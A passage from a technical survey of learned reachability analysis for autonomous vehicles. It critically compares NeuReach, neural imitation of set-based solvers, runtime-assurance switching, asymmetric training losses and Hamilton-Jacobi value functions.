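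| Van der Pol | 39.2 | 0.001 | 76.4 | 0.002 |
| Quadrotor | 373.9 | 0.019 | 1,025,146.2 | 0.021 |
| F-16, starting from balls | 28,153.7 | 0.004 | 62,651.5 | 0.004 |
| F-16, starting from boxes | 31,465.9 | 0.025 | – | – |

DryVR does not accept boxes as starting sets, so the last row has no figures for it. On the jet engine, NeuReach's sets were less than half the size of DryVR's and missed a third as many states. On the quadrotor, DryVR's sets had about 2,700 times the volume of NeuReach's, making them roughly 14 times as wide in each direction. Sun and Mitra attribute the difference to the network's flexibility and to the ellipsoids, which can be narrow in one direction and wide in another.

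The NeuReach paper does not compare its method with set propagation or other methods that use the equations of motion. It argues that such tools cannot handle some of the systems, and that comparing running times would make no sense because the tools start over for each query. But the two small models are common test cases for verification, and running a sound method on them would have shown how its sets compare with NeuReach's ellipsoids.

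Training took several minutes, after which computing a reachable set for the quadrotor took about 0.3 milliseconds on a workstation. The learned function returns only the matrix C, and Sun and Mitra do not say whether the 0.3 milliseconds include simulating the centre.

An error of 0.019 means that about one quadrotor state in 53 lay outside its predicted set. For the F-16 with boxes, one state in 40 did. Sun and Mitra count the F-16 as verified because the predicted tube stayed above the ground. This result is weaker than a sound method would give, because the aircraft's true altitude can lie outside the tube.

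These errors are also measured per state, but a single state outside the prediction can be enough for a collision. An F-16 run has 600 time steps, so an error of 0.025 means that 15 of them fall outside the prediction on average. The share of runs that leave the prediction at least once could be far higher than 2.5 per cent. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter measure, counting a trajectory as a violation if it leaves the tube at any instant. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026) likewise fits balls, ellipsoids or zonotopes to whole trajectories, so its guarantee covers the full horizon.

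### What followed NeuReach

*Verse* (2026), a tool for verifying scenarios with several vehicles, has since applied NeuReach to simulated cars, offering it as one of three methods for computing reachable sets. Its examples include a scenario with two cars, verified once with NeuReach and once with DryVR. The example is meant to show that users can switch methods, not to measure how often the predicted sets miss a car.

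Other designs change what the network predicts. In *Conformalized Reachable Sets for Obstacle Avoidance With Spheres* (2024), a paper on robot arms, the network takes the index of a time interval as an input and returns both the centres and the radii of spheres around the joints, so the robot no longer has to simulate a central trajectory. *PCA-DDReach* (2025) trains a network to predict single trajectories instead of sets. It then uses the verification tool NNV to compute all the outputs the network can produce from a given starting set, and enlarges the result to allow for the network's errors.

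Some recent networks predict reachable sets step by step instead of directly at any given time. *Transformer-Accelerated Interpolated Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (2026) uses a network to predict each zonotope in a sequence from the ones before it, then adjusts the zonotopes with conformal calibration, a statistical correction. The vehicle network of Fan and colleagues is a one-step operator, which predicts only the next set and has to run repeatedly.

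### A bound that is normally empty

Sun and Mitra also prove a limit on NeuReach's error. Their Theorem 1 applies to N independent training samples and any positive number ε. With a probability of at least 1 − 2 exp(−2Nε²),

error ≤ (mean capped hinge loss) + (12/α) · L_g · √(p/N) + ε

The error is the probability that a new random state, reached from a new random starting set at a random time, lies outside its predicted ellipsoid. The capped hinge loss is the hinge loss with a maximum of 1. The network has p adjustable parameters, and L_g limits how fast g can change with them. The middle term allows for overfitting, since a network with many parameters can fit its training samples closely and still do badly on new ones.

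Sun and Mitra use the theorem to justify their design, because with enough samples the error cannot be much larger than the training loss. They do not work out the bound for their default settings, so the calculation that follows is not theirs, and neither is the objection after it. For a system with two variables and balls as starting sets, the network has four inputs (two coordinates of the centre, the radius and the time), two layers of 64 neurons and four outputs. That makes 4,740 parameters. With N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the middle term is

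12,000 × √(4,740 / 100,000) × L_g ≈ 2,600 L_g.

The error is a probability, so an upper limit above 1 is uninformative. The limit can be below 1 only if L_g is less than about 0.0004, in which case changing the network's parameters would barely change its predictions. If L_g were 1, NeuReach would need about 680 billion samples just to bring the middle term down to 1. The last term matters much less, because with ε = 0.01 the theorem's failure probability is only four in a billion.

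The theorem also requires independent samples, but NeuReach takes a hundred from each trajectory. A trajectory that is far from the centre after 5 seconds is probably still far from it after 5.05 seconds. Counting each of the 1,000 trajectories as one sample makes the middle term ten times as large. Trajectories from the same starting set are not independent either, and counting each of the 100 starting sets as one sample makes the term 32 times its original size.

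NeuReach's measured errors were small, but its theoretical error bound is vacuous, so the evidence for its accuracy comes from the tests and not from the theorem. A new test set can provide a useful bound for any method, including a neural network. If none of 1,000 new random trajectories leaves the predicted set, the error is at most 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, according to the formula that Dietrich and colleagues give.

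### What random runs leave out

A network could score perfectly on random runs and still miss the worst allowed behaviour, which may almost never occur at random.

NeuReach requires a deterministic simulator, one that always returns the same trajectory for the same starting state, so it cannot directly represent a driver's changing inputs. A user could include them as extra starting variables. For a car whose acceleration can range from −3 to 3 m/s², these could be five accelerations that each last 0.2 seconds, each drawn uniformly from that range. Full acceleration or full braking for the whole second changes the speed by 3 m/s, but in random runs the five accelerations largely cancel out. The speed changes by no more than about 1.9 m/s in 99 per cent of the runs, and the change comes within 10 per cent of the 3 m/s limit in only one run in about 61,000. A predicted set can therefore cover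 99 per cent of the runs and still leave out a full second of emergency braking, which is common enough on real roads.

Shorter intervals make the problem worse. With 20 intervals of 0.05 seconds, 99 per cent of the runs stay within about 1 m/s, and with 100 intervals they stay within about 0.45 m/s. Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023) note more generally in *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets* that each refinement adds uncertain variables, so plain random sampling is poorly suited to disturbances that vary continuously.

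In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) contrast two measures of a missed region, its probability and the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets, which is the greatest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point of the other. In the example, a set that runs from −1.9 to 1.9 m/s misses 1 per cent of the probability but has a Hausdorff error of 1.1 m/s.

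They prove that the number of random runs needed to keep the Hausdorff error below r can grow as (e^(LT)/r)ⁿ. Here n is the number of state variables, T is the horizon, and L limits how quickly neighbouring trajectories separate. Suppose LT is 1, the permitted error is a tenth of the starting set's radius, and the method may fail 5 per cent of the time. Their formula then gives a minimum of 210 runs for two variables and 7.3 million for six. These figures are for the worst case in a class of systems, so a particular car may need fewer runs. The result covers only systems without free inputs. Liu and colleagues warn that, with inputs, important regions may be very unlikely to be sampled, depending on how the inputs are drawn.

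The predicted set can be enlarged to cover the missed states, but guaranteeing that a small fixed margin is enough takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dietrich and colleagues consider starting states drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, one for each variable, and a measure of how far each resulting state lies outside the prediction. If this measure changes by at most K per unit of distance between starting states, and a share ε of the resulting states lies outside, the worst violation can be as large as K × ε^(1/d). For one miss in a thousand, that is 0.03K with two variables and 0.32K with six.

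### Searching for the extremes

Sun and Mitra already used a partial remedy in their tests of NeuReach by drawing starting states only from the boundary of X₀. For a differential equation without free inputs, trajectories that start on the boundary of X₀ end on the boundary of the reachable set. An ellipsoid that contains all of these end points also contains the points between them. Uniform draws from the whole of X₀ would fall mostly in the interior. In a disc, for example, only 19 per cent of the points lie in the outer tenth of the radius. The test trajectories also started on the boundary, so the reported errors are for the states that are hardest to cover.

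Boundary sampling barely helps with the accelerating car. If the five accelerations are extra starting variables, their allowed values form a five-dimensional box. A random point on the box's surface usually has only one acceleration at its limit, and the other four still tend to cancel out.

In *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, Lew and Pavone (2020) suggest a distribution that favours values near the limits. If each of the five accelerations is either full braking or full acceleration, one run in 16 reaches an end of the speed range. With 20 intervals, about one run in 524,000 does.

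Their main proposal is adversarial sampling, which uses earlier runs to find more extreme ones. The algorithm simulates a batch of random runs and measures how far each one lies from the centre of the batch, relative to the spread of the batch. It computes how this distance depends on the run's starting state and inputs, then changes them in the direction that increases the distance. Any value that leaves its allowed range is moved back to the nearest allowed value. The algorithm then simulates the altered runs and adds their states to the set. In the example, a run that ends 0.5 m/s above the average moves further out if any of its accelerations rises. The algorithm therefore raises all five. If the steps are large enough or there are enough of them, all five accelerations reach 3 m/s², which gives the true limit.

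The example is easy because more acceleration always means more speed. In a nonlinear system, the search can stop at a run that no small change makes more extreme, even though a more extreme run exists. Lew and Pavone's guarantee holds only as the number of runs grows without limit. With a finite number of runs, if the true reachable set is convex, the convex hull of the sampled states always lies inside it, so a monitor that relies on the hull can miss states the vehicle could reach.

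Liu and colleagues compared adversarial and random sampling on simulated robot arms. According to their fitted curves, halving the Hausdorff error for an arm with four state variables takes about 12 times as many runs with random sampling and 7 times as many with adversarial sampling. With eight state variables, it takes about 65 and 23 times as many, respectively. Adversarial sampling therefore needs a smaller increase in runs to halve the error, but that increase still grows as variables are added.

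Some systems require no search. Lew and colleagues add a second vector to each simulation that tracks a direction in the state space, and at every moment they apply the disturbance that pushes the state furthest in that direction. They prove that the runs from all initial directions together give the exact convex hull of the reachable set. On the straight road, the extreme runs are full acceleration, full braking, and runs that switch once between the two, such as half a second of each. The theory requires disturbances to enter the equations linearly, and the steering angle in the bicycle model does not. In its basic form, the theory also requires as many disturbances as state variables, though they give an approximation for systems with fewer.

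A developer could add extreme runs from any of these methods to NeuReach's training data, since its loss can be computed on any simulated state. The measured error would then depend on how the developer chose the runs and would no longer estimate how often ordinary driving leaves the predicted set. Training on sets from a sound solver removes the need to search for extreme runs, because those sets already contain every extreme state the model allows.

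## Learning to imitate a set-based solver

A solver that takes ten seconds to compute a set is too slow to use in a moving car, but a developer can run it offline on a large number of starting sets and train a network to reproduce its results. Each training example contains a complete set, so the network can learn by ordinary regression to output the list of numbers that represents it. Sun and Mitra instead trained NeuReach on single simulated states, so it had to learn to fit an ellipsoid around them.

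The solver's reachable sets, which serve as training labels, include extreme states that random simulations miss. They also include some unreachable states, because the solver over-approximates, and they are valid only for the equations it used. The network reproduces the labels inexactly, so its predictions can omit reachable states even if every label is sound.

The idea of training a network to imitate a verification tool predates its use in cars. *How to Learn a Model Checker* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2017) proposed replacing a general-purpose model checker, a program that determines whether a system can violate a requirement, with a trained model. Fan and colleagues point out that the group's later networks classify individual states and do not predict a future reachable set. With a predicted set, a monitor can check against whatever obstacles are on the road instead of being limited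 to the question a classifier was trained on.

### A predicted set as the switch between two controllers

Bogomolov, Hekal, Hoxha and Yamaguchi applied predicted reachable sets to driving in *Runtime Assurance for Autonomous Driving with Neural Reachability* (2022). In *Neural-Reachability*, the code that accompanies the paper, Abdu-Hekal defines the task as estimating a system's reachable sets with deep networks, given a set of initial conditions, a set of disturbances and a bounded time interval.

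The code uses the network to monitor a model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans a short sequence of commands by optimising over a model of the car's motion. The controller attempts five manoeuvres: driving straight in a lane close to a kerb, turning left, turning right, making a U-turn, and changing lanes because of a roadblock. If the predicted sets for a planned action touch an obstacle, the car stops.

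Abdu-Hekal's companion program, *Neural-Reachability-Simplex*, replaces the halt with a full simplex architecture. It simulates a race on the F1TENTH platform, which models cars at a tenth of normal size. By default, one car drives around a track with five stationary obstacles. The model predictive controller drives the car at first, and the network predicts the reachable set for each sequence of commands it generates. When a predicted set meets an obstacle, control passes to Follow the Gap, a simpler method that steers towards open space. The network keeps predicting reachable sets for the first controller's commands, and control returns to that controller as soon as one of these sets meets no obstacle.

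A predicted set that is too small can therefore endanger the car, either by leaving the unverified controller in charge when it should be replaced or by returning control to it while the obstacle is still close.

Toyota's patent document *SYSTEMS AND METHODS FOR ONLINE MONITORING USING A NEURAL MODEL* (2024) describes a very similar arrangement and gives more detail about the network. The network takes the unverified command and the vehicle's initial condition, and outputs the positions and orientations the vehicle could reach within a bounded time. If these meet the criteria for a collision, the vehicle carries out a second controller's safety command instead. Bogomolov later worked with Abate and colleagues on a method that adds a validation step while the car drives.

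Fan and colleagues adopt the idea of a neural operator from the 2022 paper, but argue that its sets take too many numbers to describe for a network to learn them well, making it ineffective in complex traffic. They also criticise earlier networks for relying on simple kinematic models. They did not run the older design on their own scenarios, so their results don't show how much worse it would have done. The older design also had to handle turns at junctions, while all of Fan and colleagues' scenarios are on straight roads.

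### One million examples from NNV

The car model of Fan and colleagues adds sideways speed and yaw rate to the four state variables of the kinematic bicycle model, which are two position coordinates, heading and forward speed. The controls are acceleration and steering angle. The equations include sideways tyre forces, with fixed values for the car's mass (1,500 kg), its resistance to turning, the stiffness of its tyres and the distances from the centre of mass to the axles (1.2 and 1.4 m).

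Several tyre terms have the forward speed in the denominator, so the equations break down as the car comes to rest. The tests avoid this by starting at 4 to 8 m/s and predicting about a second ahead. A monitor that responds to danger by braking would eventually need a model that also works when the car is almost stationary.

To create the training data, Fan and colleagues drew initial values for every variable uniformly and ran NNV for several steps from each draw. At each step, NNV turns the current set into a star set, moves it forward in time by one step and uses linear programs to find the lowest and highest value of each variable. Each training example consists of the limits on the eight states and controls before a step and the limits on the six states after it. One run yields several examples because the result of each step is the starting set of the next. They collected 1,000,000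 examples for training and 200,000 each for testing and validation.

In their driving tests, one NNV step took about 10.25 seconds. A single process would need 166 days to compute 1.4 million labels at that speed, so they presumably ran many processes at once or ran the solver faster offline. NeuReach, by comparison, learned from 1,000 simulated trajectories. New labels must be computed whenever the car changes, because the network works only for the constants in its training data. Fan and colleagues think classical methods have the same limitation, though a solver needs only the new constants. They suggest making the constants additional inputs to the network, which would require training examples from many different cars.

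The network follows BERT, a text-processing design that uses self-attention to process each word in a sentence in relation to the others. Here the car's variables take the place of words, so the network can learn, for instance, how the heading affects the sideways motion. An initial layer expands the input, eight BERT-style blocks process it, and two fully connected layers output the centre and radius of each variable's new range. Training took 600 passes through the data on one graphics card.

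After training, Fan and colleagues compared the network's predicted rectangle of positions with NNV's, using recall and precision. Recall is the share of NNV's rectangle that the predicted one covers, and precision is the share of the predicted rectangle that lies inside NNV's. For a single step, average recall was 0.9965 on the training data and 0.9918 on the validation data, and average precision was 0.9953 and 0.9904. The small drop from training to validation data means that the network had not just memorised its examples.

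### What twelve numbers leave out

Fan and colleagues represent each set as a box, although they call it a zonotope. Their definition starts with a centre and one generator per variable, which could express dependence between variables, but then keeps only a centre and a radius for each variable. A box in six variables therefore takes 12 numbers, while Fan and colleagues estimate that the star sets take on the order of 100,000. They consider this reduction essential for training the network.

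The reduction could have been less drastic. A zonotope with six generators that can point in any direction takes 6 + 36 = 42 numbers to describe, and one with 60 generators takes 366. Either could have represented, for example, the fact that a faster car is further ahead.

How much accuracy this loses depends on the road, and on a straight road the loss can be zero. In the earlier example of a car that may brake or accelerate at will, two thirds of the box after one second is unreachable, but a second step from this box still gives the exact limits on position, 6.25 and 26 m. The furthest position after two seconds comes from the corner of the box where the car is both furthest ahead and fastest, and the car can reach that state. The nearest position also comes from a corner that the car can reach.

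The discarded dependence matters more in a turn. Suppose a car's position is uncertain by 1 m either way along its direction of travel and 0.25 m either way across it. If the car travels parallel to one of the axes, the box fits exactly and has an area of 1 m². Halfway through a right-angled turn, when the car is at 45 degrees to the axes, the box has sides of 1.77 m and an area of 3.1 m². Boxing at every step of the turn would also cause the wrapping effect. The cars in Fan and colleagues' tests start within four degrees of the road's direction, which is close to the best case for boxes.

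Recall and precision do not measure this loss, because the labels are boxes too. A network that copied the labels perfectly would score 1 on both measures and still overestimate as much as the labels do.

### Errors over five steps

The network predicts only one step at a time, so the monitor feeds each predicted box back into it to predict further ahead. Fan and colleagues first tested this with a single car on a straight road five metres wide. For each of 100 runs, they drew the speed, heading, sideways position and a constant control at random, and gave each quantity a small uncertainty, such as 0.25 to 0.5 m either way for the sideways position. The car, 3.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, had to stay within the road. To check this, they enclosed in an octagon all the ground the car could cover, given its range of positions and headings.

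The second scenario adds another car a random short distance ahead. Its acceleration and steering may take any value in the range from which the first scenario drew its controls. The two cars' octagons must not overlap. The table below gives the results for the first scenario's car and the second scenario's front car. The area columns show recall divided by precision, which is approximately the area of the predicted rectangle as a share of NNV's.

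| Step | Single car: recall | Single car: precision | Single car: area | Car in front: recall | Car in front: precision | Car in front: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.986 | 0.989 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.987 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.979 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.969 | 0.988 | 0.981 |
| 4 | 0.960 | 0.987 | 0.972 | 0.976 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| 5 | 0.951 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.972 | 0.974 | 0.998 |

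For the single car, recall falls by almost a percentage point per step while precision hardly changes. The predicted rectangle shrinks relative to NNV's and is about 3.5 per cent smaller by step 5. Noisier predictions alone would have lowered both recall and precision. The errors therefore tend to make the sets too small, which is the dangerous direction. The car in front shows no such trend, and its recall rises between steps 3 and 4. Its controls are much less certain, so its set grows quickly, and an error of a few centimetres is a smaller share of it.

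In one step of a typical single-car run, the missing area is small. With uncertainties in the middle of Fan and colleagues' ranges, the rectangle of possible positions after one second is roughly 2.4 m long and 0.85 m wide. A recall of 0.951 leaves out a strip 12 cm deep if the missing part is all at the front, or 4 cm wide if it is all on one side.

These figures are for only two of the six variables. A box's recall is the product of the shares covered along each axis, so if the network covers the other four variables as well as it covers position, the recall for the whole state at step 5 is 0.951³, or 0.86. Errors in the other variables also affect position, because the next step depends on them. Suppose the network's upper limit on speed falls another 1 cm/s too low with each step of 0.2 seconds. After five steps, the limit is 5 cm/s too low and the front edge of the set is 2 cm too far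 back. After 15 steps, or three seconds, the front edge is 21 cm too far back, about ten times as far as after five steps.

In general, if each step adds an error of at most η to a limit and the car's motion multiplies existing errors by at most L per step, the error after k steps is at most

η × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

For L = 1, this is kη. For L above 1, it grows exponentially with k, and for L below 1, it levels off at η/(1 − L). Good single-step results are therefore not enough to justify a long horizon. The network also received only sets from NNV as input during training, but from the second step onwards it receives its own outputs, which may differ from anything in its training examples.

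The step-by-step proof that set propagation is sound does not apply to the network's predictions either. It fails at step 1, where the predicted rectangle leaves out 1.4 per cent of NNV's on average. The prediction may still contain every state the car can reach, since NNV's sets also contain unreachable states and the network may have left out only those, but the method does not ensure this.

NeuReach avoids the accumulation by taking time as an input, but its user has to fix in advance how the controls may behave. With a one-step operator, the planner can change the controls at every step, and the same network works for any number of steps. However, each step has to wait for the previous one to finish, as in set propagation. A step took 0.099 seconds for the single car and 0.084 seconds for the car in front, so the five steps together take almost half a second. With NNV, a step took 10.25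 and 11.66 seconds, respectively.

### One hundred runs without a disagreement

The monitor reports only "safe" or "unsafe", and the network's verdict matched NNV's in all 100 single-car runs and all 100 two-car runs. If the true rate of disagreement were 3 per cent, 100 runs would still show no disagreements about 5 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ is 0.048). So with 95 per cent confidence, each result rules out only rates above about 3 per cent. A monitor that checks a car five times a second makes 18,000 checks an hour, so a 3 per cent rate would mean about 540 disagreements an hour.

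Most of the single-car runs were also easy to classify. The road's edges are 2.5 m from its middle, and the car extends 0.9 m to either side of its centre. With an average position uncertainty of 0.375 m, the car's set crosses an edge from the start if the car's centre is more than 1.225 m from the middle. The centre starts up to 2 m from the middle, and in about 39 per cent of the runs it starts beyond 1.225 m. Almost any method would classify these runs as unsafe. Many of the others start near the middle and stay well clear of both edges.

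The two verdicts can differ only if NNV's set ends very close to the edge of the road. Suppose the network's set were 2 cm too narrow on the critical side in every run. Its verdict would then be wrongly "safe" whenever NNV's set crossed the edge by less than 2 cm. Since the starting distances from the middle are spread evenly over 2 m, that happens in roughly one run in a hundred, and a test of 100 runs would contain no such case about 37 per cent of the time. Perfect agreement therefore doesn't rule out a network whose set is always too narrow on the critical side. Drawing the starting positions from a narrow band in which the set just touches the edge would have made the test much stricter with the same number of runs.

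Fan and colleagues also tested the monitor in a simulated drive in which the ego car changes lanes with another car ahead. Two standard traffic models, one for following other cars and one for changing lanes, choose the ego car's controls, and the network checks each choice over the next second. NNV also computes where the ego car is 0.2 seconds later, so the simulated car follows the same equations as the training data. The test therefore doesn't cover any difference between those equations and a real car.

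In the last scenario, five other cars surround the ego car as it tries to move one lane to the right. Fan and colleagues illustrate it with a single frame and give no recall, precision, times or rate of agreement. The example shows that the procedure runs with six vehicles, which is expected because the network treats each vehicle separately. Its accuracy in dense traffic remains unknown.

### A loss that prefers sets that are too large

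The shortfall in recall is partly due to the training loss. Fan and colleagues used the L1 loss, the average absolute difference between the predicted and correct values. It penalizes a radius that is 2 cm too small exactly as much as one that is 2 cm too large, so training does not favor the overestimate, which is the harmless error.

The predicted range of a variable contains the correct range only if its radius is too large by at least the error in its centre. Suppose the errors in the centre and the radius are independent, equally likely in both directions and similar in size. The radius is too large half the time, and large enough to make up for the error in the centre in half of those cases, so the prediction contains the correct range in one case out of four. It does so for both position coordinates in one case out of 16, and for all six variables in one out of 4,096. A network can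 therefore have a recall of 0.99 and still almost never return an over-approximation of its label.

The L1 loss also adds up errors in different units. Unless the developer rescales the variables first, a heading error of 0.0026 radians adds as much to the loss as a position error of 2.6 mm. At 6 m/s, that heading error shifts the car sideways by 1.6 cm within a second.

An asymmetric loss would charge more for a set that is too small. Let e be the distance by which a predicted limit falls short of the correct one, with a negative e for a limit that is too far out. A common choice, the pinball loss, is

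ρ(e) = τe if e ≥ 0, and ρ(e) = (1 − τ)|e| if e < 0,

added up over the lower and upper limits of all variables. With τ = 0.5, both directions cost the same, and the result is half the L1 loss on the limits. With τ = 0.99, a shortfall costs 99 times as much as an excess of the same size.

The value of τ also determines how often the predicted limits fall short. Suppose a share p of the limits is too far in. Moving all limits outwards by a small distance d reduces the loss by τpd on these and increases it by (1 − τ)(1 − p)d on the rest. These amounts are equal when p = 1 − τ, so training to the optimum with τ = 0.99 leaves one limit in a hundred too far in, compared with one in two for τ = 0.5.

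The asymmetric loss makes the predicted sets less precise. If a limit's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the optimal prediction under this loss is 2.3 cm further out. A range 85 cm wide grows by 4.7 cm, or about 5.5 per cent. A one-step operator includes this margin in the starting set for the next step, so five steps could add about 12 cm on each side. The monitor would then raise more false alarms. A developer could reduce this effect by training the network on whole sequences of five steps and applying the asymmetric loss only to the limits that affect the monitor's verdict.

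Fan and colleagues did not train on recall and precision directly, citing "the lack of suitable implementation mechanisms". But their formula for recall contains only minima, maxima, products and a division, all of which gradient descent can handle as long as the two boxes overlap. The pinball loss is no harder to compute than the L1 loss. NeuReach's loss is already asymmetric, since it penalizes states outside the ellipsoid heavily and volume only lightly.

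No such loss makes the network sound. With τ below 1, some predicted limits still fall short, and their share is 1 − τ only for cases that resemble the training data. With τ = 1, the loss does not penalise overestimates, so the network could minimise it by returning the whole road.

### A transformer between computed sets

Accumulating errors are easier to contain if a classical algorithm computes some of the sets and the network only fills the gaps between them. *Transformer-Accelerated Interpolated Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* develops this idea for linear systems with unknown matrices. As in the data-driven method described earlier, the classical algorithm moves a zonotope through every model that fits a recorded trajectory and a noise bound. This multiplies the number of generators, so the steps quickly become slow. In the tests, the first step took 1.2 milliseconds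 and the later ones took more than 400.

The method first computes a few sets, called anchors, at long time intervals. From each anchor, it then computes sets at shorter intervals up to the next anchor. The sets in one gap between anchors don't depend on those in another, so a computer can fill all the gaps in parallel. The main experiment uses two gaps of 0.15 seconds each, covering 0.3 seconds in total, with sets 0.05 seconds apart within each gap.

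Up to this point the method is sound under its assumptions. Every anchor contains all the states possible at its moment, and the short steps that start from it preserve this property. The sets are often smaller than those from a single chain of short steps, because each multiplication treats the unknown matrices as if they could change from step to step, and the anchors require fewer multiplications. The advantage grows with the horizon. Over 20 short steps, the single chain produced sets about 80 times as wide as those from a computation with known matrices, compared with 15 times as wide for the version with anchors.

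The network, a transformer, takes over the short steps. It receives the current zonotope and the next anchor and returns the zonotope one short step later. Unlike the network of Fan and colleagues, it works with actual zonotopes, so the prediction can express dependence between variables. Each zonotope has a centre and 20 generators, all vectors of five numbers, for a total of 105 numbers. The network still predicts one step at a time, but it starts afresh at every anchor. Only two sets are missing per interval, so errors can accumulate over only two steps.

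The paper compares the variants on a five-variable linear system that does not represent a vehicle. The widths are relative to the single chain of short steps.

| Variant | Time (ms) | Width | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain of short steps | 1,914 | 1.00 | contains every reachable state |
| Anchors, intervals in sequence | 1,044 | 0.84 | contains every reachable state |
| Anchors, intervals in parallel | 843 | 0.84 | contains every reachable state |
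| Anchors and transformer | 221 | 0.77 | none |
| Anchors and transformer, with margin | 221 | 0.80 | statistical |

With the transformer, the computation is almost nine times as fast as the single chain, but more than half of the time saved comes from the anchors and does not require a network. The transformer takes up very little of the remaining time. In a breakdown of one run, the second anchor took 207 of 212 milliseconds, so a faster network would save almost no time. The speed-up also shrinks as the horizon grows, because the computer has to work out the anchors one after another. With six short steps per interval, the speed-up is 18-fold for two intervals and 12-fold for six.

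The transformer's raw sets are 8 per cent narrower than those the classical algorithm computes from the same anchors. Its training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and correct numbers, which, like the L1 loss, penalises errors in either direction equally. To correct for this, the method widens every predicted set by a margin. It measures how far simulated states fall outside the predicted limits on examples held back from training, then chooses a margin that would have been enough in 95 per cent of those examples. Here the margin was 0.013, compared with a starting set that extends 0.1 either way in each variable.

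The widened set is guaranteed to contain a new state at a given moment with a probability of at least 95 per cent. A somewhat larger margin extends this guarantee to all moments between two anchors. It holds only if new cases resemble the held-back examples. Those examples came from single chains of short steps, but in use the transformer starts from anchors, which are different sets. The paper says experiments confirm that the guarantee carries over, but it reports only plots and widths, not how often states stayed inside.

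On this system, the margin could easily keep reachable states inside the predicted sets, because sets computed from data were three to four times as wide as sets computed from known matrices. A prediction could miss a good part of its label without excluding any state the system reaches. Fan and colleagues do not measure this slack in their labels, and a network that imitates a tighter solver has less of it. When containment must be guaranteed at every moment, the paper recommends going back to the classical computation between the anchors, which takes 843 milliseconds instead of 221.

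## Learning a function whose sign marks the dangerous states

The networks described so far return a shape, which the monitor must compare with everything the car could hit. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, the monitor compares it with every static obstacle, closely spaced points along the track edges, and the reachable sets of the other cars. The verdict is sound only if the program completes the comparison.

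A value function V(x, t) removes this second step. It is positive if the car can still avoid a collision from state x and zero or negative if it cannot. Because the function already accounts for the obstacles, a trained network can classify a state with one evaluation.

### Working back from the collision

The sets in the earlier sections were forward reachable sets, which start from the car's present state. The backward reachable set starts from the collision. It contains every state from which the car can no longer avoid colliding within the horizon. (Most papers call it a backward reachable tube, because the collision may happen at any moment up to the horizon.)

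Suppose a car that can brake at a = 8 m/s² is closing on a stopped car. At speed v its stopping distance is v²/(2a), which is 6.25 m at 10 m/s and 25 m at 20 m/s. The backward set is every combination of speed and gap in which the gap is no larger than the stopping distance.

The two kinds of set can give opposite results. At 10 m/s with a gap of 8 m, a car that may also accelerate at 3 m/s² could travel 11.5 m in one second. The forward set overlaps the stopped car and the monitor raises an alarm, although braking would still leave 1.75 m to spare. At 20 m/s with a gap of 24 m, the forward set for one second ends at 21.5 m, so the monitor raises no alarm, even though the car is already one metre too close to stop in time.

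A longer horizon would correct the second error. A backward set computed for only one second would also miss the danger, because after one second of full braking the car is still 8 m short of the obstacle. In either case, the horizon must cover the whole evasive manoeuvre, which takes 2.5 seconds here.

*Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) explains that a safe control always exists outside the backward set, but that on the set's boundary the car has to apply a particular one. A monitor must therefore intervene while V is still slightly positive, because by the time V turns negative it is too late.

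If the other car is moving, the set depends on what its driver might do. Suppose the ego car drives at 20 m/s behind a car at 15 m/s, and both can brake at 8 m/s². In the worst case, the front car brakes fully at once, and the ego car needs a gap of 10.9 m. If the front car never brakes harder than 3 m/s², 2.5 m is enough, and if it keeps its speed, 1.6 m is enough. These narrower assumptions allow the ego car to follow much more closely, but the verdict is wrong if the other driver violates them. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) therefore makes both the assumed human controls and the confidence in that assumption adjustable during the drive.

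### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs inequality

To define V for a general vehicle, let l(x) be the signed distance to the failure set, positive outside a collision and negative inside one. From here on, u stands only for the ego vehicle's controls, and d for everything it cannot control, including the other driver. The ego vehicle chooses u to maximize the smallest value of l between now and the end of the horizon T, while an imagined opponent chooses d to minimize it. V(x, t) is this smallest value when both play optimally. The opponent can react to the controls applied so far but cannot foresee later ones.

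V satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, t), l(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

H(x, t) = max over u of min over d of ∇V(x, t) · f(x, u, d)

The gradient ∇V gives the rate at which V changes with each state variable. Its dot product with the equations of motion f is the rate at which the car's motion changes V. The Hamiltonian H is that rate under the best control and the worst disturbance. The term ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes at a fixed state as the time left for a collision runs down. When the control and disturbance are both optimal and the closest approach still lies ahead, H and ∂V/∂t cancel and V stays constant.

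The term l − V prevents V from exceeding the present distance to a collision, since the smallest distance over the horizon cannot be larger than the distance now. It also ensures that a car that hits something and drives on still counts as having crashed. The condition at T sets the margin equal to the present distance when no time remains.

For the stopped car and a long enough horizon, V = gap − v²/(2a). The gap shrinks at the rate v, and braking at the rate a shortens the stopping distance at the same rate, so H is zero and the inequality holds. If the car coasts, the gap shrinks but the stopping distance doesn't, so at 10 m/s the car loses 10 m of margin per second. The gradient of V therefore also identifies the best evasive control, which a forward set does not.

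Although computation on a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, Weekly and Bayen have made the classical solver fast enough for a moving vehicle if the model is small. On a workstation graphics card, their solver recomputes the set for a three-variable pursuit between two vehicles 112 times a second, with 51 grid points per axis. For a four-variable pursuit, it recomputes the set 61 times a second with 31 points per axis, but each computation takes 0.22 seconds with 51. Above four variables, they still recommend splitting up the problem or learning the value function.

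### DeepReach

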